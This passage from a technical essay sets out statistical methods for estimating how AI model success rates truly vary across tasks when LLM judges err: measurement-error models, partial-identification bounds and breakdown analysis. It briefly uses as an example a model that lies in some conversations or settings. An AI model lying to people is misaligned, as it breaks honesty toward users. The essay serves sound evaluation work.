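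Econometricians have found much weaker conditions under which several flawed measurements reveal a true distribution. The central result is from Yingyao Hu and Susanne Schennach's *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (2008). It allows errors to depend on the true value in almost any way and doesn't require a bell curve or a straight line. For three judges, the equation is:

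P(scores j, y and z) = sum over true scores t of P(t) × P(j | t) × P(y | t) × P(z | t)

The left side is how often the three scores occur together, which the evaluator can observe. The right side contains the distribution of true scores and each judge's error pattern, which are unknown. Hu and Schennach prove that the unknowns have only one solution under three main conditions:

- The judges' errors are independent of one another once we know the true score.
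- The scores are informative enough that different distributions of true scores would produce different distributions of judged scores.
- For one of the judges, some known feature of the judged scores, such as their mean, median or most common value, equals the true score at every level.

The first two conditions let the evaluator sort the tasks into groups with the same true score. The equation gives the size of each group and the distribution of each judge's scores within it, but not the group's true score, which the third condition supplies. If one judge's median score is always correct, each group's true score is that judge's median score in the group.

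An evaluator cannot test the third condition from the scores, however many there are. Suppose the evaluator changes a group's assumed true success rate from 30% to 40% and adjusts the other groups' rates so that they remain distinct. The group sizes and judged scores stay the same, so the equation fits exactly as well as before. The condition is a claim about the judge that the evaluator has to support with evidence from outside the scores.

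The model's assumption about grader error can still be weaker than the one it replaces. Suppose a grader gives 2-point proofs the correct grade 60% of the time and 5 points otherwise, and always grades perfect 7-point proofs correctly. The average grades are 3.2 and 7, which shrinks the true difference from 5 points to 3.8. The median grades are 2 and 7, which are correct. An evaluator who knows only that the grader is right more than half the time at every level can therefore recover the true difference from the medians, while the other two measurements can shrink or exaggerate it by any amount.

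This flexibility is less useful for pass rates. If a judge treats all tasks with the same true rate alike, the median pass rate over 28 attempts is within 3 points of the mean. In that case, assuming the median is correct amounts to assuming the judge has almost no persistent error. The first condition is also hard to meet with a panel of language models, because they often make the same mistakes.

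### When the noise varies with the true score

Chen's conditional location-scale model addresses the milder problem in which only the size of the repeat noise is related to the true score. Write Y for a task's observed score and σ for its standard error. The model is:

Y = θ + noise with standard deviation σ

θ = m(σ) + s(σ) × τ

The average m(σ) and standard deviation s(σ) of the true score θ can both change with the standard error σ. The remaining variation τ has the same distribution at every σ, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The usual method is the special case in which m and s are constant.

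To fit the model, the analyst first estimates m(σ), the average of Y at each level of σ, and s²(σ), the variance of Y at that level minus σ². The analyst then subtracts m(σ) from each score and divides by s(σ), which puts all the scores on a common scale where standard methods can estimate the shape of τ. Finally, the analyst shrinks each score toward the average for tasks with similar noise instead of the overall average.

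For example, suppose half the tasks in a set are long and half are short. An evaluator whose grader makes no errors can make only 7 attempts at each long task but makes 28 at each short one. True success rates average 40% on the long tasks and 60% on the short ones, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. If the AI passes 5 of 7 attempts at a long task, ordinary shrinkage moves its score from 71% toward the overall average of 50%, giving 61%. The conditional model moves it toward the long-task average of 40%, giving 53%.

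In Chen's application to American neighborhoods, this made a large difference. One simulation used the measure described earlier, the chance that a Black child from a poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Without information about the neighborhoods, ordinary shrinkage achieved none of the possible reduction in squared error, and the new method achieved 95%. With that information, the figures were 56% and 97%. Chen also used each method to choose the top third of neighborhoods in each area. Black children from poorer families reached an average income rank of 38.07 out of 100 in the neighborhoods chosen by raw estimates, 38.23 in those chosen by ordinary shrinkage, and 38.65 in those chosen by the new method.

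Pass-or-fail scores need one more step because a task's estimated standard error depends on its pass rate. Chen suggests replacing the pass rate with the arcsine of its square root, whose noise is nearly the same at every true rate. The number of attempts may still predict the true rate, as in the example above, but the conditional model can allow for that.

The new method improves the scores of individual tasks, but it gives the same overall spread as simple subtraction, because the average of s²(σ) plus the variance of m(σ) equals the variance of Y minus the average noise variance. It also can't correct a judge's persistent error.

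### Limits on the judge's error rates

The last family uses some labels but tries to get more out of them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model fails from a small set of attempts with human labels and a much larger set with only a judge's verdicts. Write T for the true rate, S for the judge's sensitivity and F for its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share q = F + (S − F)T of attempts. The method looks for the T, S and F that make all the data most likely, by maximizing:

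n₁₁ log(TS) + n₁₀ log(T(1 − S)) + n₀₁ log((1 − T)F) + n₀₀ log((1 − T)(1 − F)) + m₁ log q + m₀ log(1 − q)

Each n is the number of labeled attempts with a given human label (first digit) and judge's verdict (second digit). Each m is the number of unlabeled attempts with a given judge's verdict. Without further restrictions, the resulting estimate is about as precise in large samples as the best tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

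Shen and colleagues add limits on S and F, requiring each error rate to stay within a 75% interval around its estimate from the labels. Intervals this narrow will miss the true value about a quarter of the time, which the researchers accept in exchange for less variable estimates. On toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. Estimating the error rates separately for attempts on which the judge was more or less confident reduced this error by up to about 30%, similar to having 40% more labels.

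Wrong limits on the error rates bias the estimates, and more data won't remove that bias. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has 400 labeled attempts and 5,200 unlabeled ones. The estimated average success rate has a standard error of about 2 points without limits and 1 point if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. If the evaluator fixes the false-positive rate at 25% when it is really 30%, the estimated average is about 3 points too high, and dividing the observed spread by the resulting slope of 0.65 gives 18.5 points instead of 20.

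They estimate the overall rate, so they average the results from the different confidence levels. To estimate the spread across tasks, an evaluator would need a separate estimate for each task or group of tasks, and would soon run out of labels. If a task has only one labeled success and the judge passed it, the 75% interval for sensitivity runs from 35% to 94%, which is too wide to restrict the answer much.

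### Which true spread does each model give?

The table applies each family to the judged scores that the compressing and exaggerating judges share.

| Model | Assumption that sets the scale | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|
| Item response | Quality has a standard deviation of one | 1 unit, with no conversion to points |
| Severity and inconsistency | The judged score rises one point per true point | 12 points |
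| Several measurements | The judge's average is correct at every true score | 12 points |
| Conditional location-scale | The noise averages zero at every true score | 12 points |
| Constrained likelihood | Sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate 30% on every task | 20 points |
| Constrained likelihood, by group of tasks | Sensitivity is 100%, and the false-positive rate rises with the judged rate, from 9% at 36% to 47% at 84% | 10 points |

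The estimate of 12 points is wrong for both judges. The method with several measurements can also give either correct answer if the evaluator changes the third condition. The estimate becomes 20 points if the evaluator assumes that the judge's average is 30 points plus 0.6 times the true score, and 10 points if the assumed average is 1.2 times the true score. With an item response model, known true rates on a few tasks would also lead to the correct answer. For example, if tasks with judged rates of 36% and 84% have true rates of 10% and 90%, the slope is 0.6.

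Constrained likelihood can distinguish the two judges because it uses labels, but the labels must be grouped correctly. If the evaluator pools all the labels for the exaggerating judge, the sensitivity is 100% and the average false-positive rate is 20%. The corrected average is then exactly 50%, but the spread is 15 points instead of 10.

### Checks that can reject a model

The most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with labels not used to fit it. The comparison should cover tasks at both ends of the range. For example, an evaluator could choose the few tasks with the lowest judged rates and the few with the highest, and use new attempts to confirm that the two groups' judged rates average 36% and 84%. Experts could then label 40 attempts from each group. With the compressing judge, they should find about 4 successes in the first group and 36 in the second. With the exaggerating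 judge, they should find about 12 and 28. A simple cut-off between the two predictions would pick the wrong judge only about 1% of the time.

A difference in error rates can be even easier to detect. The exaggerating judge never fails a successful attempt, so a single confirmed success graded as a failure rules it out. The compressing judge fails one success in ten, so it would pass 30 labeled successes in a row only 4% of the time. This test needs few labels because it compares two specific judges, but another exaggerating judge might also fail some successes.

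The evaluator can also plant answers of known quality among the model's attempts, for instance by inserting an error into a verified solution. Zhu's science answers, which contained a known selection of claims, worked similarly. Planted answers can cover cases that a model rarely produces, such as excellent answers to very hard tasks. The evaluator can also use them to test the condition that can't be tested from scores alone. If a grader's median is assumed to be correct, its median grade on proofs built to be worth 2 points should be 2.

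Planted answers have to resemble the AI's own work. If all the planted failures are obvious ones, which the exaggerating judge mostly catches, its false-positive rate will look like 9% everywhere, and the corrected spread will be about 13 points instead of 10. If the judge grades planted answers differently than the statistical model predicts, either the statistical model is wrong or the planted answers are unrepresentative. Labels on some real attempts can show which.

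A good fit to the judged scores is much weaker evidence. A bad fit shows that something in the model is wrong, but both accounts of the two judges fit perfectly, and holding back some of the judged scores for testing wouldn't help tell them apart. Chen checks the neighborhood results by adding random noise to make two independent versions of each estimate, then using one to choose neighborhoods and the other to evaluate the choice. This check doesn't depend on the location-scale model, but it assumes that the original estimates are right on average. If the judge were biased, both versions would contain the same bias.

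Simulations from the fitted model have a similar limit. Cong and colleagues generated artificial grades from their model, refitted it to those grades, and compared the new estimates with the original ones. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.999 for the graders' abilities and 0.896 for the difficulty of the answers. This shows that the procedure can find the right values when the model is true, but not whether the model is true. An evaluator who did the same with the compressing judge would recover a spread of 20 points, and one who did it with the exaggerating judge would recover 10.

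## What can be concluded when the dependence is unknown?

The statistical models above derive a single value for the true spread from the judged spread by assuming something about the judge. An evaluator who can't defend such an assumption can instead report bounds on the true spread, which economists call partial identification.

### Bounds from two standard deviations

The true score is the judged score minus the error. A difference between two quantities varies least when they rise and fall together, and most when they move in opposite directions. If the evaluator knows both standard deviations but not how judged scores and errors move together, then:

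|SD(J) − SD(E)| ≤ SD(T) ≤ SD(J) + SD(E)

Stoye (2010), in *Partial identification of spread parameters*, describes the same reasoning for experiments. An experiment shows how outcomes are distributed with and without a treatment, but not how much the treatment changes any one person's outcome. The spread of these changes across people is smallest if the two outcomes are perfectly positively dependent and largest if they are perfectly negatively dependent.

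In the running example, the judged spread is 15 points and the total error has a standard deviation of 12.0, so the true spread is between 3.0 and 27.0 points. It is actually 20 points.

Removing the repeat noise narrows this range, because the noise is unrelated to the expected judged rates and can't hide or imitate true differences. The remaining judged spread is 12 points and the persistent error is 8, so the true spread is between 4 and 20 points. It is actually 20 because this judge's persistent error falls in an exact straight line as the true rate rises.

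If the evaluator also assumes that persistent error doesn't rise with the true score, the covariance is zero or negative. The true variance is then at least 144 − 64 = 80, and the range for the true spread becomes 8.9 to 20 points. Subtracting all of the error variance also gave 8.9 earlier, which was a bad estimate of the spread but is a valid lower bound under this assumption.

An evaluator may instead know something about the slope. As calculated earlier, a straight line with a slope between 0.5 and 0.8 implies a true spread of 15 to 24 points. If the expected judged scores scatter around the line, that scatter accounts for part of the 12-point judged spread. Allowing for scatter of up to 6 points lowers the bottom of the range to 13 points and leaves the top at 24.

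The two kinds of information can be combined. As shown earlier, subtracting the error variance from the judged variance leaves (2β − 1) times the true variance, where β is the slope. Scatter doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to both variances. The difference here is 80, so the true variance is 80/(2β − 1). A slope of 0.8 gives a true spread of 11.5 points, and a slope of 0.6 gives 20. A slope below 0.6 would require a persistent error larger than 8 points.

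| What the evaluator knows or assumes | True spread |
|---|---|
| Judged spread of 15, total error of 12.0 | 3.0 to 27.0 points |
| Judged spread of 12 and persistent error of 8, after removing noise | 4 to 20 points |
| The same, and persistent error doesn't rise with the true score | 8.9 to 20 points |
| The same, and the slope is at most 0.8 | 11.5 to 20 points |
| Judged spread of 12, straight line with a slope of 0.5 to 0.8, error size unknown | 15 to 24 points |

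### What a bounded scale adds

Success rates are between 0% and 100%, so their variance is at most the average rate times one minus the average rate. If the average is 50%, the spread can be as large as 50 points, so this limit doesn't help in the running example. The limit is much more useful for rare behaviours. If a model lies in 2% of conversations on average, the spread across settings is at most 14 points, as in the earlier example of a model that always lies in one setting out of fifty. If the evaluator also knows that the rate is at most 10% in every setting, the limit falls to 4 points.

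The range of judged rates also limits how much a judge can compress true differences. If a judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every task, its expected judged rate always lies between its false-positive rate and its sensitivity. Suppose the expected judged rates run from 36% on one task to 84% on another. The slope, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, must then be between 0.48 and 1. A judged spread of 12 points therefore corresponds to a true spread of 12 to 25 points. The evaluator can calculate this range without trusted labels.

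This range depends on the assumption that error rates are constant. The exaggerating judge, whose false-positive rate varies, produces the same judged scores from a true spread of 10 points. The lowest and highest observed rates are also partly due to luck, so the evaluator should remeasure those tasks with new attempts.

### Where the error size could come from

An evaluator can estimate the judged spread and the repeat noise from the judge's verdicts, but the size of the persistent error is harder to find. An evaluator with enough labels to measure that error on the same tasks could also measure its covariance with the true score, and wouldn't need these bounds. The bounds are more useful when the only evidence is a published figure for the judge's accuracy, since such figures rarely show how the errors vary with quality.

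The standard deviation of a judge's persistent error depends on how its disagreements with experts are spread across tasks, as well as on how often they occur. If a judge disagrees with experts on 10% of attempts overall, the absolute size of its persistent error averages at most 10 points across tasks. But if all the disagreements fall on a tenth of the tasks, the standard deviation could be as high as 32 points. If the overall rate is still 10% but the rate on each task is at most 20%, the standard deviation is at most 14 points.

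Studies like those of proof grading, where judges gave weak work too much credit, could support the assumption that error doesn't rise with the true score. An assumption based on such studies is justified only to the extent that their tasks resemble the evaluator's own. Trusted labels are the best source of limits on the slope.

### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Without any limits on the judges' errors, even a large panel says nothing about the true rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* gives a short proof. Suppose several judges grade every attempt, and take any pattern of verdicts, such as two passes and a fail. If T is the true success rate, then:

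share of attempts with the pattern = T × its share among successes + (1 − T) × its share among failures

The evaluator observes only the left side of the equation. If every pattern of verdicts is equally common among successes and failures, the equation holds for any T from 0 to 1. The verdicts would then be unrelated to the truth, but the judges could still agree with one another, for example because they all like the same writing style.

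We still can't narrow down the true rate if we add the assumption, which may seem reasonable, that successes tend to get at least as many passes as failures do, because the two could get equally many. The paper shows that several common versions of this assumption leave the true rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. A method guaranteed to give an interval containing the true rate 95% of the time would therefore have to report that whole range at least 90% of the time. The range for three judges discussed earlier is narrower only because it uses an outside limit on how dependent their errors are.

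### Minimum sensitivity and specificity

Limits on the judge's accuracy do narrow the range. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is at least a, its specificity is at least b, and it passes a share w of attempts. It passes at least a share a of the successes, so w is at least aT. It passes at most all of the successes and a share 1 − b of the failures, so w is at most T + (1 − b)(1 − T). Rearranging gives:

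(w + b − 1)/b ≤ T ≤ w/a

Limits below 0 become 0, and limits above 1 become 1. With w = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the true rate is between 33% and 75%. The true rate would be 33% if the judge passed every success and 40% of failures, and 75% if it passed 80% of successes and no failures. For a pass-or-fail judge, these bounds are the tightest possible without further information.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* tests them on 1,000 responses that experts had checked for toxicity, of which 65% were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% as toxic, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. Treating that sensitivity and specificity as minimums puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as judges didn't narrow this range, because their own ranges contained GPT-4's. Using only the number of judges that flagged each response, and not which ones, widened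 the range to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction would have given exactly 65% from the same GPT-4 figures, because those figures come from the responses being corrected. The bounds are wider because they allow the judge to be more accurate than its measured error rates imply. They don't allow it to be less accurate, so the minimums need to be set cautiously. The paper also calculates the minimums as lower confidence limits that hold for all three judges at once with 95% confidence, which widens GPT-4's range to 46.8% to 74.4%.

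The 75% intervals that Shen and colleagues use for estimation are too narrow for this purpose. If a judge passes 18 of 20 labeled successes, their interval for sensitivity is about 78% to 94%. A one-sided 95% lower limit from the same labels is 72%.

Running the judge several times on each attempt can narrow the range of possible true success rates if the evaluator records how many times each attempt passed. In a simulation in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, a judge graded each item five times, and 65% of items were truly positive. Assuming the judge's average accuracy was at least 70% on both positives and negatives, the overall pass rate put the share of truly positive items between 38% and 81%. Using the full distribution of passes per item narrowed the range to between 48% and 78%.

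### Limits on the share of wrong verdicts

Economists derived bounds like these long before language models. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that when errors in the data make it impossible to determine a quantity exactly, it can often still be bounded.

Data are contaminated when which records are bad is unrelated to their true values, and corrupted when it may depend on those values in any way. Suppose a judge passes 60% of attempts and up to 20% of its verdicts are unreliable. If which verdicts are unreliable is unrelated to whether the attempts succeeded, the true success rate is between 50% and 75%. Allowing it to depend on success widens the range to between 40% and 80%.

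Similar bounds apply when group membership is uncertain instead of the scores. Stoye notes that Molinari obtained essentially the same bounds in 2008 for data with some records in the wrong category, assuming only a limit on how often this happens. An evaluator faces this problem when comparing rates of misbehaviour between subjects if an automatic classifier sorted the conversations by subject.

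### From task intervals to a spread

If the minimum sensitivity and specificity hold on every task, each task has its own interval for the true rate. The spread of the true rates across tasks is smallest when every rate is as close as possible to a common value, and largest when the rates are at the ends of their intervals. The table shows this for five tasks from the running example, with a minimum sensitivity of 0.8 and a minimum specificity of 0.6.

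| Expected judged rate | Interval for the true rate | Rate that gives the smallest spread | Rate that gives the largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0% to 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 48% | 13% to 60% | 59% | 13% |
| 60% | 33% to 75% | 59% | 75% |
| 75% | 58% to 94% | 59% | 94% |
| 84% | 73% to 100% | 73% | 100% |

The smallest spread is 9 points and the largest is 42. The tasks' actual rates are 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 90%, a spread of 29 points. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the range for all 200 tasks in the running example is about 5 to 35 points. This is wider than the 12 to 25 points found for constant error rates because the judge can now be lenient on some tasks and strict on others.

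Minimums from pooled labels may not hold on every task. In the earlier example, the judge was more lenient on hard tasks, and its specificity was 0.66 over all labeled failures but 0.60 on the hard tasks. Using 0.66 as the minimum gives a lower limit of 24% for the success rate on hard tasks, which is above the true rate of 20%.

The intervals also depend on accurate judged rates. With 28 attempts per task, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence in all 200 judged rates at once must allow about 34 percentage points either way for a task with a judged rate of 60%. The method therefore works best when there are many attempts per task, or when it is applied to the spread between a few large groups of tasks.

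### Computing the smallest and largest spread

Ferson, Ginzburg and colleagues, in *Exact Bounds on Finite Populations of Interval Data*, give a fast method for the smallest variance. It starts by sorting all the ends of the intervals, which divides the scale into zones. For each zone, the steps are:

1. Assume that the average rate is somewhere in the zone.
2. Set each task whose interval is below the zone to its highest possible rate, and each task whose interval is above the zone to its lowest.
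3. Average these rates, and give that average to all the remaining tasks.
4. Keep the result only if the average really is in the zone.

The answer is the smallest variance among the results. If all the intervals share a point, every task could have the same true rate, so the smallest variance is zero. In the five-task example, the intervals for the middle three tasks share the range from 58.3% to 60%. The intervals for the first and last tasks lie outside that range, at 45% and 73.3%, which average 59.2%.

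The largest variance always occurs with each task's value at the lower or upper end of its interval, but 200 tasks have 2²⁰⁰ combinations of ends. Ferson and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They note that trying every combination for about 300 values would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Usually the evaluator doesn't need to try every combination of interval ends. When the same minimums apply to every task, both ends of a task's interval rise with its judged rate. Stoye shows that the spread is then largest when every task with a judged rate below some cut-off is at the lower end of its interval and every task above the cut-off is at the upper end. With 200 tasks, that leaves at most 201 combinations to try.

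The problem is harder when some intervals lie inside others, for example because the minimums differ between kinds of task. Even then, once the average is known, nearly every task belongs at whichever end of its interval is further from the average. The choice is unclear only for tasks whose midpoints are very close to the average. For 200 tasks with intervals 40 points wide, that is within 0.1 points.

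*The algorithm by Ferson et al. is surprisingly fast* (Černý, Rada and Sokol, 2019) proves that the average running time of a method based on this idea grows only slightly faster than the number of values. The proof assumes that the intervals' midpoints and widths are random and unrelated. Evaluation data won't meet this assumption exactly, since a pass rate from 28 attempts can take only 29 values and many tasks will tie. But tasks with identical intervals are interchangeable, so the evaluator only has to decide how many of them to place at each end of the interval.

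### When the labels miss some tasks

Trusted labels may not cover every kind of work. Ameur and colleagues construct an example in which the judge's error rates are known for short attempts but not for long ones, which make up 20% of an agent's attempts. Successes on the short attempts contribute 44.5 percentage points to the agent's overall success rate. The long attempts could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the error rates for short attempts to the long ones gives an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

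Stoye's bounds for missing data extend this to the spread. Suppose the labels cover 80% of tasks, and the true success rates on those tasks average 50% with a spread of 20 points. If the remaining tasks could have any success rate, the spread over all tasks is between 17.9 points, when the remaining tasks all have a rate of 50%, and 28.6 points, when half of them have a rate of 0% and half have a rate of 100%.

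A weak assumption about which tasks are missing can narrow the range. If harder tasks are at least as likely as easier ones to lack labels, the missing tasks can't all be easy. For a bell-shaped distribution of success rates on the covered tasks, Stoye's method then gives about 19 to 27 points. The range narrows only slightly because the missing tasks could still all have a success rate of zero.

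### How much dependence would overturn a conclusion?

Breakdown analysis measures how bad the errors would have to be to reverse a given conclusion. The name is related to the breakdown point in robust statistics, which is the share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, a working paper by Horowitz and Manski, connects that concept to their bounds. In the simplest case, a judge passes 60% of attempts and the evaluator concludes that the model succeeds more than half the time. That conclusion holds as long as fewer than 10% of the verdicts are wrong.

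The evaluator can calculate what each possible value of the true spread implies about the judge. The table shows the results for the running example, where the judged spread is 12 points and the persistent error is 8.

| True spread | Correlation between persistent error and true score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | +1.00 | 3.0 |
| 5 points | +0.69 | 2.1 |
| 8.9 points | 0 | 1.0 |
| 12 points | −0.33 | 0.78 |
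| 15 points | −0.60 | 0.68 |
| 20 points | −1.00 | 0.60 |

The conclusion that the true spread is at least 5 points is robust. It fails only if the correlation between the judge's errors and the true scores is above 0.69, which would mean that the judge more than doubles true differences. The conclusion that the spread is at least 10 points is fragile, because it fails if the correlation is above about −0.13. That range includes zero, so an evaluator who thinks the errors might be unrelated to the true scores can't rely on this conclusion.

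The same check works for a comparison between two models. If the judged spreads after noise removal are 12 points for model A and 9 for model B, A's true spread is also larger unless the judge's slope for A is at least a third higher than its slope for B. In the computer architecture study described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro's slopes for its own answers and for other models' answers differed by about 9%. A difference of that size wouldn't reverse the comparison, but the study was too small to rule out a larger difference.

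For a rare behaviour, the breakdown point is roughly equal to the measured gap. In the earlier example, a 4-point difference in false-positive rates explained the whole result.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) applies breakdown analysis to changes in how researchers design benchmarks. It compares papers from the first eight months of 2024 and 2026, and tests whether each change would survive if up to 5% of the labels in each year were wrong. Errors at that rate could shift a change by up to 10 percentage points if they went in opposite directions in the two years. Four of the larger increases survive, while some smaller differences could be either increases or decreases. Across 13 subject categories, only two declines survive even when the limit is lowered to 3%. The paper notes that these results don't show that the actual error rates are below the limits.

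Flipping labels at random is a much weaker test. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, includes 1,000 simulations with random flips based on how often labelers disagreed. The models' rankings hardly changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random flips tend to compress all the models' scores by similar amounts, which leaves the ranking intact. A judge could change the ranking with far fewer mistakes if those mistakes all favored one model.

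### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Stoye acknowledges that worst-case bounds can be too wide for practical work, as a range of 5 to 35 points may be, and that the extremes often come from implausible cases. In the table above, a true spread of 4 points requires a judge that triples every difference. If the evaluator has good reason to think the slope is at most 1, the lower limit rises to 8.9 points. Stating this assumption is better than picking a number in the middle without explanation, because readers can see what narrowed the range and reject the assumption if they disagree.

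*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a review of three decades of this work, argues that data and credible assumptions can be informative without giving an exact answer. Some decisions need only one end of the range. With the minimum error rates used for the five tasks, the spread is at least 9 points, so the model isn't equally good at all of them. The model must also be better at the task with a judged rate of 84% than at those with rates of 36% and 48%, since the intervals don't overlap. An evaluator could act on that comparison without knowing the spread.

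Evidence that the judge makes at least a certain number of mistakes can be as useful as evidence that it doesn't make too many. The intervals for the five tasks set only minimums for the judge's accuracy, so they allow for a perfect judge. If labels showed that on every task the sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.95 and the false-positive rate was between 25% and 35%, the interval for a judged rate of 60% would shrink from 33–75% to 42–58%. The range for the spread across the five tasks would shrink from 9–42 points to 22–36.
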